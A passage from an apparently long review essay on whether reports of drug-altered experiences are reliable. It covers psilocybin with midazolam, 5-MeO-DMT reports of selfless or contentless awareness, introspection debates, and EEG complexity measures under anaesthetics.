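Midazolam may also have changed the experience itself. A sedated person could have a duller trip and therefore less to remember, which would also explain why higher doses went with less insight. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that took psilocybin without midazolam, but the trial record on Syfrah lists only one group. Psilocybin can also affect memory, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the forgetting was due to midazolam. Everyone knew which drugs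 they were taking, so expectation could have influenced both the descriptions and the later ratings. The link between forgetting and well-being is particularly uncertain because, with eight people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

The study shows a difference between what people say during an experience and what they can recall later, even though all eight participants were awake and talking. The amnesia was only partial, so the study doesn't show that someone can have a full psychedelic experience and remember nothing of it.

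Recordings from electrodes on the volunteers' scalps give some evidence that midazolam did not simply cancel the trip. *Electrophysiological effects of psilocybin co-administered with midazolam*, a 2025 analysis of these recordings, found that fast beta waves grew stronger in the first 15 to 30 minutes. Over the next six hours, activity weakened across all the frequency bands, while signal diversity, a measure of how varied and hard to compress a recording is, increased. The researchers could predict signal diversity better when they included the volunteers' scores on a questionnaire about altered states, so the recordings seem to reflect something about the trip and not just sleepiness.

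The researchers concluded that psilocybin keeps its effects when given with midazolam. That is reasonable if it means that some effects remained. The recordings can't show that the effects were as strong as usual, because nobody took psilocybin alone. One would also expect the early rise in beta waves from midazolam, since it is a benzodiazepine.

A second trial includes the missing comparison. FindATrial's *Midazolam with psilocybin for mild declines in emotional wellbeing* lists 60 planned participants, and Veeva describes four combinations, pairing different doses of psilocybin with either midazolam or a placebo. If people given midazolam describe equally intense experiences at the time but remember less of them, it will be much harder to argue that midazolam merely weakened the trip.

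Some studies of surgical patients found fewer dream reports after benzodiazepines. The drugs may have prevented the dreams, but the pilot suggests another possible explanation, that patients dreamed as usual and then forgot the dreams.

### Recollection, familiarity and false alarms

Psychologists distinguish two ways of recognising something. In recollection, a person retrieves specific details, such as where they met someone and what they talked about. Familiarity is only the feeling of having come across something before, as when a person recognises a face on a bus but can't remember the name or where they met.

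In an interview, *On The Cinco Sins of Psychedelic Research* (Doss and Fejer, 2024), Manoj Doss, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says his research found that psychedelics impair recollection but leave familiarity intact or even strengthen it, while other drugs impaired both.

He and his colleagues tested this further in *Psilocybin and 2C-B at Encoding Distort Episodic Familiarity* (2024). Twenty volunteers took psilocybin, the synthetic psychedelic 2C-B and a placebo on separate occasions, and neither they nor the staff knew which was which. While the drug was active, they looked at unpleasant, neutral and pleasant pictures. The next day, they took two memory tests on the pictures. The drug had worn off by then, so any difference had to come from how they had taken in the pictures and not from trouble retrieving them.

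Both psychedelics tended to weaken recollection. Estimates of familiarity unexpectedly fell too, but the volunteers' mistakes suggest that the pictures had not become less familiar. After either drug, people were more likely to mistake a new picture, especially an emotional one, for one they had seen, because it felt familiar. Researchers call this a false alarm.

Stronger feelings of familiarity can produce a lower score, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after placebo, people rate the familiarity of old pictures at 7 out of 10 and new ones at 3. After psilocybin, they rate them at 8 and 6. Both kinds feel more familiar, but the gap that lets a person tell old from new has shrunk from 4 to 2. The drug can change how familiar the new pictures feel even though the person first sees them when sober, because they may resemble pictures from the day before.

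People's confidence in a memory may not show whether it is mistaken. After taking the drugs, volunteers tended to judge their own memory less accurately for neutral and unpleasant pictures, but more accurately for pleasant ones. Further analyses gave this result less support.

If people remember their own trips in the same way, free descriptions will leave out a lot, because they depend on recollecting details. A questionnaire asks people to recognise a description, and they may agree with an item because it seems familiar, even if they never had the feeling it describes. Questionnaires would then overstate some effects that free descriptions understate. This is a guess, because remembering a photograph somebody showed you may differ from remembering a vision of your own.

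The dissociative drugs seem to damage memory more. Barrett, Carbonaro and colleagues (2018), in *Double-blind comparison of the two hallucinogens psilocybin and dextromethorphan*, tested 20 experienced users of hallucinogens. Dextromethorphan blocks NMDA receptors, as ketamine does, and is a common cough medicine at much lower doses. Each person had five sessions: one with a placebo, three with different doses of psilocybin and one with a high dose of dextromethorphan. They sorted 36 words into natural and man-made things. More than three hours later, they had five minutes to write down or say as many of the words as they could remember, and then tried to pick them out from a list that included 36 new ones.

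Higher doses of psilocybin impaired people's memory for events more, but dextromethorphan impaired it more than any dose of psilocybin. Neither drug lowered scores on a brief clinical test for general confusion, so people can seem reasonably clear-headed while storing memories badly. The true effects may be larger, because three people on the highest dose of psilocybin and four on dextromethorphan were too affected to complete all the tests. The memory test took place in the same session, so part of the loss may have come from retrieving the words while the drug was still active.

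Ketamine can still interfere with recall when a person wakes from it and is immediately asked for a report. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (Kangaslampi and Lietz, 2025) lists ketamine and sedatives among the drugs that can disrupt retrieval and increase false memories. Asking early leaves less time for forgetting, but the drug is more likely to affect the answer. An immediate report is therefore not always more accurate than one from the following morning, and researchers would benefit from collecting both.

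A separate problem is that old memories retrieved on a psychedelic may be inaccurate. Some patients in psychedelic therapy have recalled traumatic events that they say they had not remembered before. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin*, a comment on a report of several such cases, objects that the report had not shown the memories to be true, though it doesn't claim they were false. A memory can feel vivid and certain without being accurate, and psychedelics tend to increase people's sense of certainty.

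We should be equally cautious about people's confidence in their memories of the trips themselves. In *Epidemiology of classic psychedelic substances*, a Norwegian internet survey, about 92 per cent of users said they remembered their most memorable psychedelic experience quite or very clearly. The question favoured well-remembered trips, and nobody checked the memories. Kangaslampi and Lietz point out that an experience can be memorable without being accurately remembered. A person may always remember taking LSD on a beach and feeling at one with the sea, but be wrong about the order of events or what they thought at the time. Some parts may also be missing, like the gaps people describe at the peak of a high dose of 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting psychedelic.

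### Why a meta-analysis found no clear impairment

*Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics* (Basedow, Majić and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies that tested memory in a total of 553 people on full doses. Eleven studies found no effect on at least one test, and 11 found an impairment on at least one, including two studies that found both. The remaining study found an improvement.

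When Basedow and colleagues combined the results suitable for meta-analysis, people on psychedelics scored 0.81 standard deviations lower than those on placebo. That is a large difference, which would put the average person on a psychedelic below about 79 per cent of the placebo group. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from an impairment of 1.78 standard deviations to an improvement of 0.17. It included zero, so the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

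This doesn't contradict Doss's findings, because the estimate is so imprecise that it fits a severe impairment about as well as a slight one. Only five of the 16 studies in the memory analysis tested psychedelics, and the rest tested MDMA (ecstasy). MDMA did impair memory significantly, by 1.06 standard deviations, but the difference between MDMA and psychedelics was not significant either. Basedow and colleagues describe the evidence for memory impairment by psychedelics as preliminary, and don't conclude that the drugs leave memory unharmed.

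The analysis also combined very different tests. In some, people repeated a string of digits, which takes a few seconds. In others, they learned a list of words or recalled a story. A drug could leave someone able to repeat seven digits but badly impair what they remember the next day. Almost 89 per cent of the variation in the memory results came from differences between results within the same study, and about 1 per cent from differences between studies. This would be expected if the effect depends on the kind of memory tested, though differences in dose and timing within a study could also contribute.

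A recognition test can hide a drug's effect on memory if researchers count only correct recognitions. If a drug weakens recollection but makes everything feel more familiar, a person may still recognise many of the pictures they saw earlier. They would also mistake more new pictures for old ones, and researchers would find the impairment if they counted these false alarms too.

The tests of delayed recollection are the part of this literature most relevant to reports of experience. They suggest that people forget details of what happened on a psychedelic, and to some extent misremember them. People almost never forget having had a trip at ordinary doses, but a patient may forget the only experience they had under anaesthesia.

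### What a report rate can tell us

A few lines of algebra show how much forgetting and false memories matter when researchers count reports. Let *e* be the probability that a patient had an experience under the drug, *r* the probability that someone who had one recalls and reports it, and *f* the probability that someone who had none reports one anyway. The share of patients who report an experience is then

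report rate = *er* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term counts true reports and the second counts false ones. Researchers observe only the total. In an invented hospital, 5 per cent of patients report a dream, roughly as in the large clinical studies. Very different situations could produce that figure:

| Had an experience (*e*) | Report it if they had one (*r*) | Report one if they had none (*f*) | Report rate | Share of silent patients who had an experience |
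|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0% | does not apply | 5% | 5% | 0% |

In the second row, half the patients had an experience and nine out of ten of those forgot it. Out of 100 patients, 5 report a dream and 95 don't, but 45 of those 95 (about 47 per cent) had an experience. This is a milder form of Dennett's operation. The last row, where every report is false, is closer to his view of dreams. In the third row, 40 per cent of the reports are false, even though only one in 40 patients without an experience invents one.

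More patients would make the 5 per cent more precise but would not help to choose between the rows. That takes separate estimates of *r* and *f*. If researchers had them, and *r* was larger than *f*, they could rearrange the formula to find *e*:

*e* = (report rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

When few people report an experience, a small error in the false-report rate can greatly change the estimate of how many had one. If 5 per cent of patients report an experience and *r* is 30 per cent, a false-report rate of 2 per cent implies that about 11 per cent had one. Raising the false-report rate to 4 per cent reduces the estimate to about 4 per cent.

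A high report rate is stronger evidence of experience than a low one. In the trial of a protocol to promote dreaming, 69 per cent of surgical patients reported a dream. Even if 10 per cent of patients without an experience reported one, at least 66 per cent of all patients must have had one, and more if some forgot. Most of the reports could be false only if patients made up dreams very often. But staff had told these patients to expect dreams, so we can't estimate their false-report rate from a study with neutral instructions.

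Researchers can estimate *r* by asking people later about an experience they are known to have had. Nicholas's team did this with psilocybin and midazolam, and the larger trial should give better estimates. The forearm studies suggest that *r* may be close to zero for brief experiences during surgery, but that figure may not apply to dreams, which may last longer or matter more to the dreamer.

Repeated interviews, like those in the Hungarian trial, give a less direct estimate because they miss any dreams that patients forgot before the first interview.

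False reports are harder to study. Kangaslampi and Lietz propose that people keep a diary for several weeks before taking a psychedelic or a placebo, recording true events along with altered and invented ones. Researchers could then test which events people accept as real. To test memories of the drug experience itself, researchers could record what volunteers say during a session and later show them their own descriptions mixed with altered and invented ones. Including a placebo group would show how often the drug leads people to accept false descriptions as their own.

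That would measure how often people accept a false description of an experience they did have, whereas *f* is how often someone who experienced nothing comes to believe that they dreamed. To measure *f*, researchers would need a group of people who certainly had no experience, and a lack of reports isn't enough to identify such a group.

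## Reports of awareness with almost no content

A patient who reports no experience may have had one and forgotten it. Some people who take 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, instead say they stayed conscious with almost nothing to be conscious of: no sights, no thoughts, no sense of time passing, and no feeling that anyone was having the experience. If they are right, a person can be conscious without most of what makes up ordinary experience, including a sense of self. But researchers can check very little in these reports because they describe almost nothing.

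### Fourteen people in two ceremonies

5-MeO-DMT activates the serotonin 2A receptor, as LSD and psilocybin do, but it also acts unusually strongly on the serotonin 1A receptor and seems to cause fewer visions. When people inhale it, the effects begin within seconds and usually fade within 30 minutes. Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, studied 14 people who already planned to take it at a ceremony. Six of them, in the Netherlands, inhaled an average of 15.4 milligrams of the synthetic drug. The other eight, in Spain, inhaled toad secretions that contain it, from several pipes, and took 28.7 milligrams on average. The ceremony facilitators chose the doses, and the researchers had no part in giving the drug.

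The participants sat with their eyes closed, each wearing a cap of electrodes that recorded their brain activity for five minutes beforehand and up to 15 minutes afterwards. As soon as the effects had worn off, Timmermann or Sanders interviewed each person for 30 to 60 minutes. Sanders then divided the transcripts into phases and sorted them into six types.

| Phase | Who described it | What they described |
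|---|---|---|
| Onset | 12 people (86%) | Body, visual field, thoughts or self rapidly dissolving, shattering or expanding |
| Immersion or merging | 6 people (43%) | Surroundings fading amid intense feelings, sometimes with a sense of becoming the feelings |
| Abstract | 6 people (43%) | A simple shape, colour or movement, without a body or thoughts |
| Everything/nothing | 4 people (29%) | Almost no distinctions: no space, time, thought, separate sensations or personal self |
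| Reconstitution | 8 people (57%) | Sounds, body, room and thoughts coming back, usually gradually |
| Afterglow | 6 people (43%) | Nearly normal experience, but clearer, happier or with fewer thoughts |

These figures count what people described, which may differ from what happened to them. For instance, all 14 recovered from the drug, but only eight described the return.

In the abstract phase, one participant felt a rose-coloured pyramid without seeing it. In the everything/nothing phase, another described a quiet, blissful "whiteness" with no observer, and said, "I was everything". Whiteness and bliss are content of a kind, although the paper's abstract describes the most extreme cases as having no content. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the state may come from too much content for attention to sort into separate things.

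With only 14 people, four reports mean that the true rate among similar people at similar ceremonies could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 per cent. Gaps in memory add to the uncertainty. Five of the eight people in Spain said that parts of the peak were very hard or impossible to recall, whereas nobody in the Netherlands, where the doses were lower, said this. If those five all went through the everything/nothing phase, and the four who described it were other people, the real number would be nine. If the four had filled a gap in memory with a description afterwards, and nobody else went through the phase, it would be zero. The researchers think there may be an ideal dose, high enough to produce the state but low enough for people to remember it.

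The participants also completed a standard questionnaire about altered states. The four who had described everything/nothing gave widely different ratings on most of its scales and similar ratings only on unity. On a scale of blissful boundlessness, the Dutch group averaged 71 per cent of the maximum and the Spanish group 59 per cent, although the Spanish group described the most extreme experiences more often in interviews. Timmermann's team blames the questionnaire, because a single rating has to cover an experience that changed from moment to moment. That explanation is reasonable, but the team trusts the interviews partly because their results fit the doses. The groups had six and eight people and different settings, so either difference could be due to chance or to something other than the drug.

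Five of the 14 brain recordings were too noisy to use. In the other nine, alpha waves weakened across most of the scalp in the first five minutes, and beta waves weakened towards the back. The researchers compared people who described a complete loss of self with the rest, and saw no obvious difference. This comparison is weak evidence on whether the brain changes when the self disappears, because they averaged each recording over the five minutes and nobody had marked when the experience peaked.

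### The micro-phenomenological interview

The evidence for a nearly empty state therefore comes almost entirely from the interviews. The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch originated the technique, and Claire Petitmengin and others later brought it into cognitive science. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works, using its older name, the elicitation interview.

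The interviewer first settles on one event, such as a single choice or a single dose of a drug. People easily slip into explaining what they usually do or what they believe happened, and each time the interviewer brings them back to that event.

Next, the interviewer asks what the person saw, heard and felt at the start, until the past scene seems more present to them than the room. The outward signs of this are that the person looks away into empty space, speaks more slowly, and uses "I" and concrete words.

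The interviewer then turns from what the person experienced to how it unfolded, asking questions that suggest as little as possible, such as "And then?" They never ask "why", because that invites justifications. They go through the event repeatedly, first to establish the order of events and then to learn what each moment was like.

A published interview with a student called Rodolphe shows how a question can change a report. He had just chosen between two photographs of women. At first he said that on seeing one of them, he told himself the other would need something special to compete. The interviewer asked whether he had said this in his head or whether something else had happened. Rodolphe then decided that there had been no words, only an emotion. His second answer may well be more accurate, since people often put a feeling into words afterwards. But by asking, the interviewer also hinted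 that the first answer might be wrong, and there was no independent way to check either one.

### Noticing a switched choice

Petitmengin's experiment was a response to two earlier pieces of research. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to how they make decisions. A Swedish team led by Petter Johansson later showed people pairs of photos of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

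Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this with 30 students, who each chose from 15 pairs. The experimenter switched the photograph three times. In two of these trials, the student looked at the wrong photograph straight away and explained the choice. In the other, the photograph lay face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes before the student turned it over. Students detected 20 of 25 switches after an interview (80 per cent) and 16 of 48 without one (33 per cent), though the number of trials varies slightly within the paper.

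The 80 per cent includes students who did not say they had noticed anything until the researchers questioned them at the end or revealed the trick. The rates were 32 and 10 per cent if we count only students who noticed as soon as they saw the photograph. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin's team argues that this hardly matters, because the interviewers suggested nothing about the faces and anyone can check the recordings. But an interviewer who knows that a switch is coming may press a student harder to remember the face.

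The experiment shows that guided recall helps people remember a face. Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' accounts of *how* they chose were reliable. They never tested this directly, although they mention that eye-tracking could show whether a student looked at the left-hand face first. They discuss four accounts from students who missed the switch, and three of these were rich and consistent. The researchers think these three students had chosen by feeling and so had no clear picture to compare. If so, whether a student spotted the switch doesn't show whether their account of how they chose was right.

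It is even harder to generalise from the photographs to 5-MeO-DMT, because the students were sober and the face they had chosen existed. An interview can help someone retrieve a memory, but not one that the drug kept them from forming. Picturing an event repeatedly might also add details to the memory of it.

### Schwitzgebel's challenge

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that people can accurately describe even their present, sober experience. He thinks that people who are calm and paying attention still make large mistakes about its basic features.

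One of his examples is vision. Most people think they see a good part of their desk clearly at any moment. He suggests staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side at arm's length. You can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is surprisingly close to the centre of your view. We see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but everything seems clear because we move our eyes to whatever we wonder about.

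Another example is thought. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel apart from inner pictures, inner speech and emotions. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Unless people's minds differ enormously, many of these experts were wrong about their own experience of thinking. Schwitzgebel suspects that people are confident about such matters because nobody shows them when they are wrong.

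The interview method deals with some of this. It guards against people answering from a theory or describing what usually happens, and because the questions come afterwards, introspection doesn't disturb the experience. The vision example even supports the method, because it suggests that guidance can correct a large mistake. Most people who do Schwitzgebel's exercises end up agreeing that the area they see clearly is tiny, and he thinks they have discovered something true, although he jokes that he may have browbeaten them.

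However, Schwitzgebel points out that researchers who relied on reports made immediately after an experience also got widely different results. In 2007 he saw no robust evidence that training solves the problem. One way to get such evidence is to check descriptions against a separate measure. In their earlier review, Timmermann and colleagues mention a pilot study in which experienced meditators looked at visual stimuli and described their state of mind, including stray thoughts. Their descriptions accounted for much of the variation in their brain responses from one trial to the next. That supports trained reports about something like distraction, which is easier to notice than the absence of a self.

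Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, suggest that the two sides may not contradict each other, because they mean different things by knowledge and expect different things from introspection. An interview can be worthwhile without being infallible. But anyone who uses the everything/nothing reports against a philosophical theory needs them to be true in the ordinary sense that Schwitzgebel questions.

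Schwitzgebel notes that people make absurd judgements in dreams and find them obvious, such as taking a seal for their sister. He thinks a dreamer could likewise judge that they are experiencing red when they aren't. A drug could perhaps similarly convince someone that all distinctions have vanished when their experience is merely confused. The person would later remember the conviction accurately, so careful interviewing would not correct it.

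### The argument from ego dissolution

Ego dissolution is the reported weakening or loss of the sense of being a self distinct from the world. Many philosophers hold that some self-awareness, however faint, is part of every experience. Reports of total ego dissolution are the basis of a short argument against them:

1. In some drug states, people have no sense of self of any kind.
2. They are conscious during those states.
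3. Therefore a person can be conscious without being conscious of themselves.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and one genuine case is enough. In *Being for no-one*, Letheby (2020) defends the argument with reports from people who took 5-MeO-DMT or the related drug DMT. One volunteer injected with DMT described becoming part of a yellow-white light, "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space". The American writer Michael Pollan described how 5-MeO-DMT blew his "I" to pieces while the terror continued without it.

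One objection to the first premise is that the sense of self may have grown to cover the whole experience, losing only its boundary. Pollan also wrote that he expanded until he was all that there was, and the participant in the whiteness said, "I was everything". Because Pollan says there was no thinker left, Letheby thinks a real loss of self is more likely, but he concedes that it is hard to decide.

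Researchers also disagree about what would have to be missing for an experience to be selfless. In *The varieties of selflessness*, Millière distinguishes six notions of self-consciousness and argues that none of them is necessary for consciousness. A person who loses one may still have the others, so "my self was gone" could mean several things. Letheby's survey of the debate, *Psychedelics*, mentions George Deane's proposal that emotion is itself a form of self-awareness, because it arises when the brain represents how the person is doing. If Deane is right, the bliss and the terror are both evidence that some self-awareness remained.

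Other philosophers, including Dan Zahavi, say that every experience has "for-me-ness", meaning that it is given to whoever has it. Letheby replies with a dilemma. If for-me-ness is something people feel, the people in the drug reports say it was absent. If it isn't felt, it is only the fact that each experience belongs to somebody, which nobody disputes. The first half of the dilemma is the weak point, because for-me-ness, if it exists, is a faint background to every waking moment, and people may be poor judges of whether it has gone. The philosophers at the seminar, for example, could not agree on whether thinking feels like anything.

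The second premise fails if people lose consciousness at the peak. They might remember their self breaking up and coming together again, with a blank in between. Letheby answers that losing all the usual contents doesn't prove that consciousness has gone, unless one assumes that consciousness needs them. He adds that people describe the peak as intensely conscious, and that the DMT volunteer and Pollan reported light and terror from the time when the self was missing.

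Reports of light and terror are good evidence of consciousness, and an argument about the self can use them. They don't support the claim that awareness can be almost empty, because a terrified person's awareness isn't empty. Reports of the emptiest states, such as falling into an indescribable void, are also the hardest to tell apart from reports of a blank.

### Whether anyone could remember having no self

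As Lin notes, people mostly give these reports after the experience has ended. In 2003 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger objected that someone who reports a selfless state from their own memory contradicts themselves. The report presupposes that the episode was part of their life, which seems to require that they were there. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti made a related argument many centuries ago. Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, set out the objection in steps:

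1. People who report a selfless experience say that they had it themselves and that it involved no self-consciousness.
2. A person can accurately remember an experience as their own only if they were conscious of themselves at the time.
3. So nobody can accurately remember a selfless experience as their own.
4. So these reports are at least partly wrong.

Selfless states might still occur on this view, but no one could give an accurate report of having been in one.

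Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "I". If Mary says after meditating, "I did not exist", she means that her sense of herself was missing, not that nobody was meditating. Letheby thinks Pollan's statement that "I" remained conscious may be only a habit of speech, because it is very hard to talk about consciousness without mentioning someone who had it.

Millière and Newen's main reply is to the second step. They cite research suggesting that the brain stores only the gist of an event and uses general knowledge to rebuild the scene when the person remembers it. Rebuilding can add the information "this happened to me", even if it was not part of the original experience. That information can also be missing, as it was for a patient known as R.B. After a head injury, he remembered scenes from his past vividly and knew he had been in them, but they felt as if they had happened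 to somebody else.

A critic could ask how people know that an episode without a sense of self was their own. Millière and Newen answer that people can usually tell a memory from something they imagined, partly because they remember doing the imagining. The episode also falls between other memories, so someone who remembers what came before and after can work out that it was theirs. For example, one psilocybin user, writing on the drug information website Erowid, described losing their ego piece by piece, then a dark void, and then flashbacks as time and geometry returned.

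This convincingly answers the charge of contradiction by showing how someone could accurately report a selfless experience, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Millière and Newen set aside general doubts about reports of altered states, and their account of memory makes two of those doubts more serious. If the brain keeps only the gist of an experience, it will probably lose a faint background sense of self, so people may remember an experience as selfless when it wasn't. And if people rebuild the middle of an episode from its beginning and end, someone who was unconscious at the peak could later remember a void they never experienced.

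### Metzinger's minimal phenomenal experience

Metzinger has also done much to make nearly empty states a research topic. He uses the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest form of consciousness, which would remain if thought, perception, and the sense of time and self all disappeared. He approached it through meditators' reports of "pure awareness", and in a 2020 paper he linked it to tonic alertness, the basic wakefulness a person has before attending to anything in particular. If such a state exists, explaining it might reveal what all conscious states have in common, without the complications of sights and thoughts. Integrated information theory allows for such awareness.

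According to Millière and Newen, Metzinger raised the memory objection again in the 2020 paper. He therefore treats these reports as a reason to investigate, but doubts that they can be taken literally when people deny that any self was present.

5-MeO-DMT appeals to Timmermann's team because it takes seconds to produce such a state, whereas meditators may need many years to reach it. However, the drug state and the meditative state may not be the same. Only four of the 14 participants came close to Metzinger's description, and overwhelming bliss has more content than plain wakefulness. The researchers present the drug as a possible model that needs better experiments.

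### Telling an experience of nothing from no experience

Suppose a woman comes round from 5-MeO-DMT and says, "There was nothing, and it was endless." She may have had an almost empty experience and remembered it. She may have been unconscious and mistaken the gap for an experience as she woke. She may have had a rich experience and forgotten everything except its mood. Or she may have felt dizzy and overwhelmed, and described this in words from a book about meditation.

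The last possibility is plausible for people who seek out a ceremony, since many will have heard of the "void" beforehand. Letheby's survey mentions Miguel Ángel Sebastián's suggestion that people describe psychedelic states as selfless because of a popular belief that these states resemble Buddhist meditation. A borrowed phrase can still be accurate, but if everyone borrows the same phrases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

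Three experiments could help. In the first, researchers would interrupt each person at a random moment after the dose and ask what they last experienced. In the second, they would recruit people who know little about such states and tell them only what safety and consent require. In the third, other volunteers would receive a brief anaesthetic after the same preparation, and an interviewer who didn't know which drug each person had taken would question both groups in the same way.

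| What happened at the peak | Asked at different moments | Little prior knowledge | Brief anaesthetic instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An almost empty experience | Those interrupted at the peak describe it | They describe it in their own words | Few describe a void |
| No experience, with the gap filled in later | Those interrupted at the peak recall only the onset | Some still describe a void | Many describe a void |
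| A rich experience, mostly forgotten | Those asked early describe more than those asked late | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| A less extreme experience in learned phrases | Those interrupted at the peak describe ordinary drug effects | Few describe a void | Depends on what they expected |

None of these would be easy to run. Someone at the peak may be unable to speak until it has passed. An anaesthetic can produce dreams, so the third group may not be free of experience. Still, if hardly anyone in that group described a void, that would be good evidence that people don't routinely describe a blank as a void. Interruptions would be more informative with an infusion than with a pipe, if researchers could hold the drug's effect steady for several minutes.

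Eye signals like those of lucid dreamers don't suit this state. A person has to remember the plan and decide to carry it out, so anyone who signalled would still be thinking. Signals could at most mark the last moment before the peak and the first moment after it. Researchers would then know how long the disputed period lasted and which part of a brain recording belongs to it.

Researchers could also use the memory gaps. At the same dose, some people may describe a void and others a blank. If brain recordings from the disputed period differed between the two groups, the groups' brains were probably in different states at the time, and the difference was not only in how people described it later. The recordings still wouldn't show whether people who reported a void had an empty experience or a richer one they forgot, because either could differ from a true blank.

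## Brain measures compared with reports

People who come round from 5-MeO-DMT, ketamine or propofol can describe only what they remember. Brain recordings don't depend on memory, so researchers have searched them for a feature that is present when a person has an experience and absent otherwise. Many of the candidates are measures of how complex the activity is. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth and colleagues, 2015) explains the idea behind these measures, which is that in a conscious brain the regions all influence one another to some extent (integration) but also behave differently from one another (differentiation).

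### How to compress a brain signal

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how varied a signal is by finding stretches that repeat earlier ones, as file-compression programs do. An algorithm reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as it reaches a stretch that has not occurred before. The more pieces it cuts, the more complex the string.

Here are two strings, each with six 0s and six 1s:

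- 010101010101
- 010011000111

In the first string, the opening 0 and the 1 after it are both new. The program can then produce the other ten digits by copying from two places back, so they count as one piece. That makes three pieces: 0 | 1 | 0101010101.

The second string also starts with a new 0 and a new 1. The next digit, 0, has occurred before, but 00 has not, so 00 becomes a piece. The same happens with 11, 000 and 111, which makes six pieces: 0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 000 | 111. The program detects only repeats, not the rule that a person can see in this string.

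Researchers then divide the number of pieces by the number they get after shuffling the same digits. If the shuffled digits break into six pieces, the first string scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

To apply this to an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, a computer writes 1 whenever the signal's strength is above its average and 0 whenever it is below. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, used nine electrodes and took 250 readings a second, so eight seconds of recording gave 18,000 digits. Schartner and colleagues found that the resulting measure of signal diversity falls under propofol.

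Random noise gets the highest possible signal diversity score because it hardly ever repeats itself. Farnes and colleagues point out that if a separate noise generator drove each neuron in a brain, the brain would have maximum signal diversity but would probably not be conscious.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) deals with this problem by measuring the brain's response to a stimulus. Researchers hold a coil against the head and send a magnetic pulse into a small patch of cortex while recording the EEG. They repeat this 150 to 300 times and average the responses, which cancels out most activity unrelated to the pulse. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response came from. It makes a grid of places and times, with a 1 wherever activity clearly exceeded its level before the pulse and a 0 elsewhere. It then compresses the grid and divides the result by the maximum complexity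 of a grid that size with the same share of 1s.

PCI is low if the response stays close to the coil, because few regions are then influencing one another. It is also low if the response spreads widely but looks the same everywhere. A high PCI requires a response that reaches many regions and differs between them.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

*Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared PCI with what people said on waking. The researchers randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to propofol, xenon or ketamine, at doses that left them unresponsive. A few minutes after the volunteers began responding again, the researchers asked what they had experienced.

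| Drug | Average PCI awake | Average PCI while unresponsive (range) | Reported an experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

Under propofol, the response to the pulse stayed near the coil and faded. Under xenon, one large, uniform wave spread across the cortex. Under ketamine, the activity moved between distant areas much as it does in waking people. Everyone on ketamine had a higher PCI than anyone on propofol or xenon.

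All six people on ketamine described long, vivid dreams with a plot, and each gave the same account an hour later. Four also hallucinated as they came round, but they could distinguish this from an earlier, longer period when their experiences had nothing to do with the laboratory. One volunteer on xenon thought they had felt something just before waking but could not say what.

This result can't show that PCI reflects experience, because everyone on ketamine reported a dream and no one on the other drugs did. PCI may have stayed high because of some effect of ketamine on the cortex that is unrelated to dreaming. To rule this out, researchers need to compare people who had an experience with people who didn't, all on the same drug.

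It is also uncertain whether the 12 people given propofol or xenon had no experiences. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all of them had experiences and forgot them, because they were healthy, had received only one drug and answered questions soon after waking. But in the experiment by Noreika's team in Turku, seven of ten men reported an experience after xenon. At that rate, the chance that none of Sarasso's six xenon volunteers would report one is less than one in a thousand. The two xenon groups were probably in different states, perhaps because Sarasso's volunteers were more deeply anaesthetised.

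The claim that ketamine leaves complexity intact may also depend on which frequencies researchers record. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* describes recordings from inside rats' skulls that included frequencies up to 175 cycles a second, whereas earlier human studies stopped at 55. Across the whole range, ketamine reduced the complexity of the rats' ongoing activity about as much as propofol did. Because the researchers studied rats and did not measure PCI, the finding doesn't contradict Sarasso's, but it does show that "complexity under ketamine" can refer to several quantities that needn't change together.

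### When signal diversity rises and PCI doesn't

Farnes and colleagues expected low doses of ketamine to raise both PCI and signal diversity. They gave ten volunteers a slow infusion and increased it every five minutes until both the volunteer and the anaesthetist were sure it was having an effect. The volunteers stayed awake throughout. Their average PCI was 0.53 before ketamine and 0.55 during it, which is not a significant difference. Signal diversity rose significantly, but only by about 0.01. Opening their eyes raised it by about 0.02, with or without ketamine.

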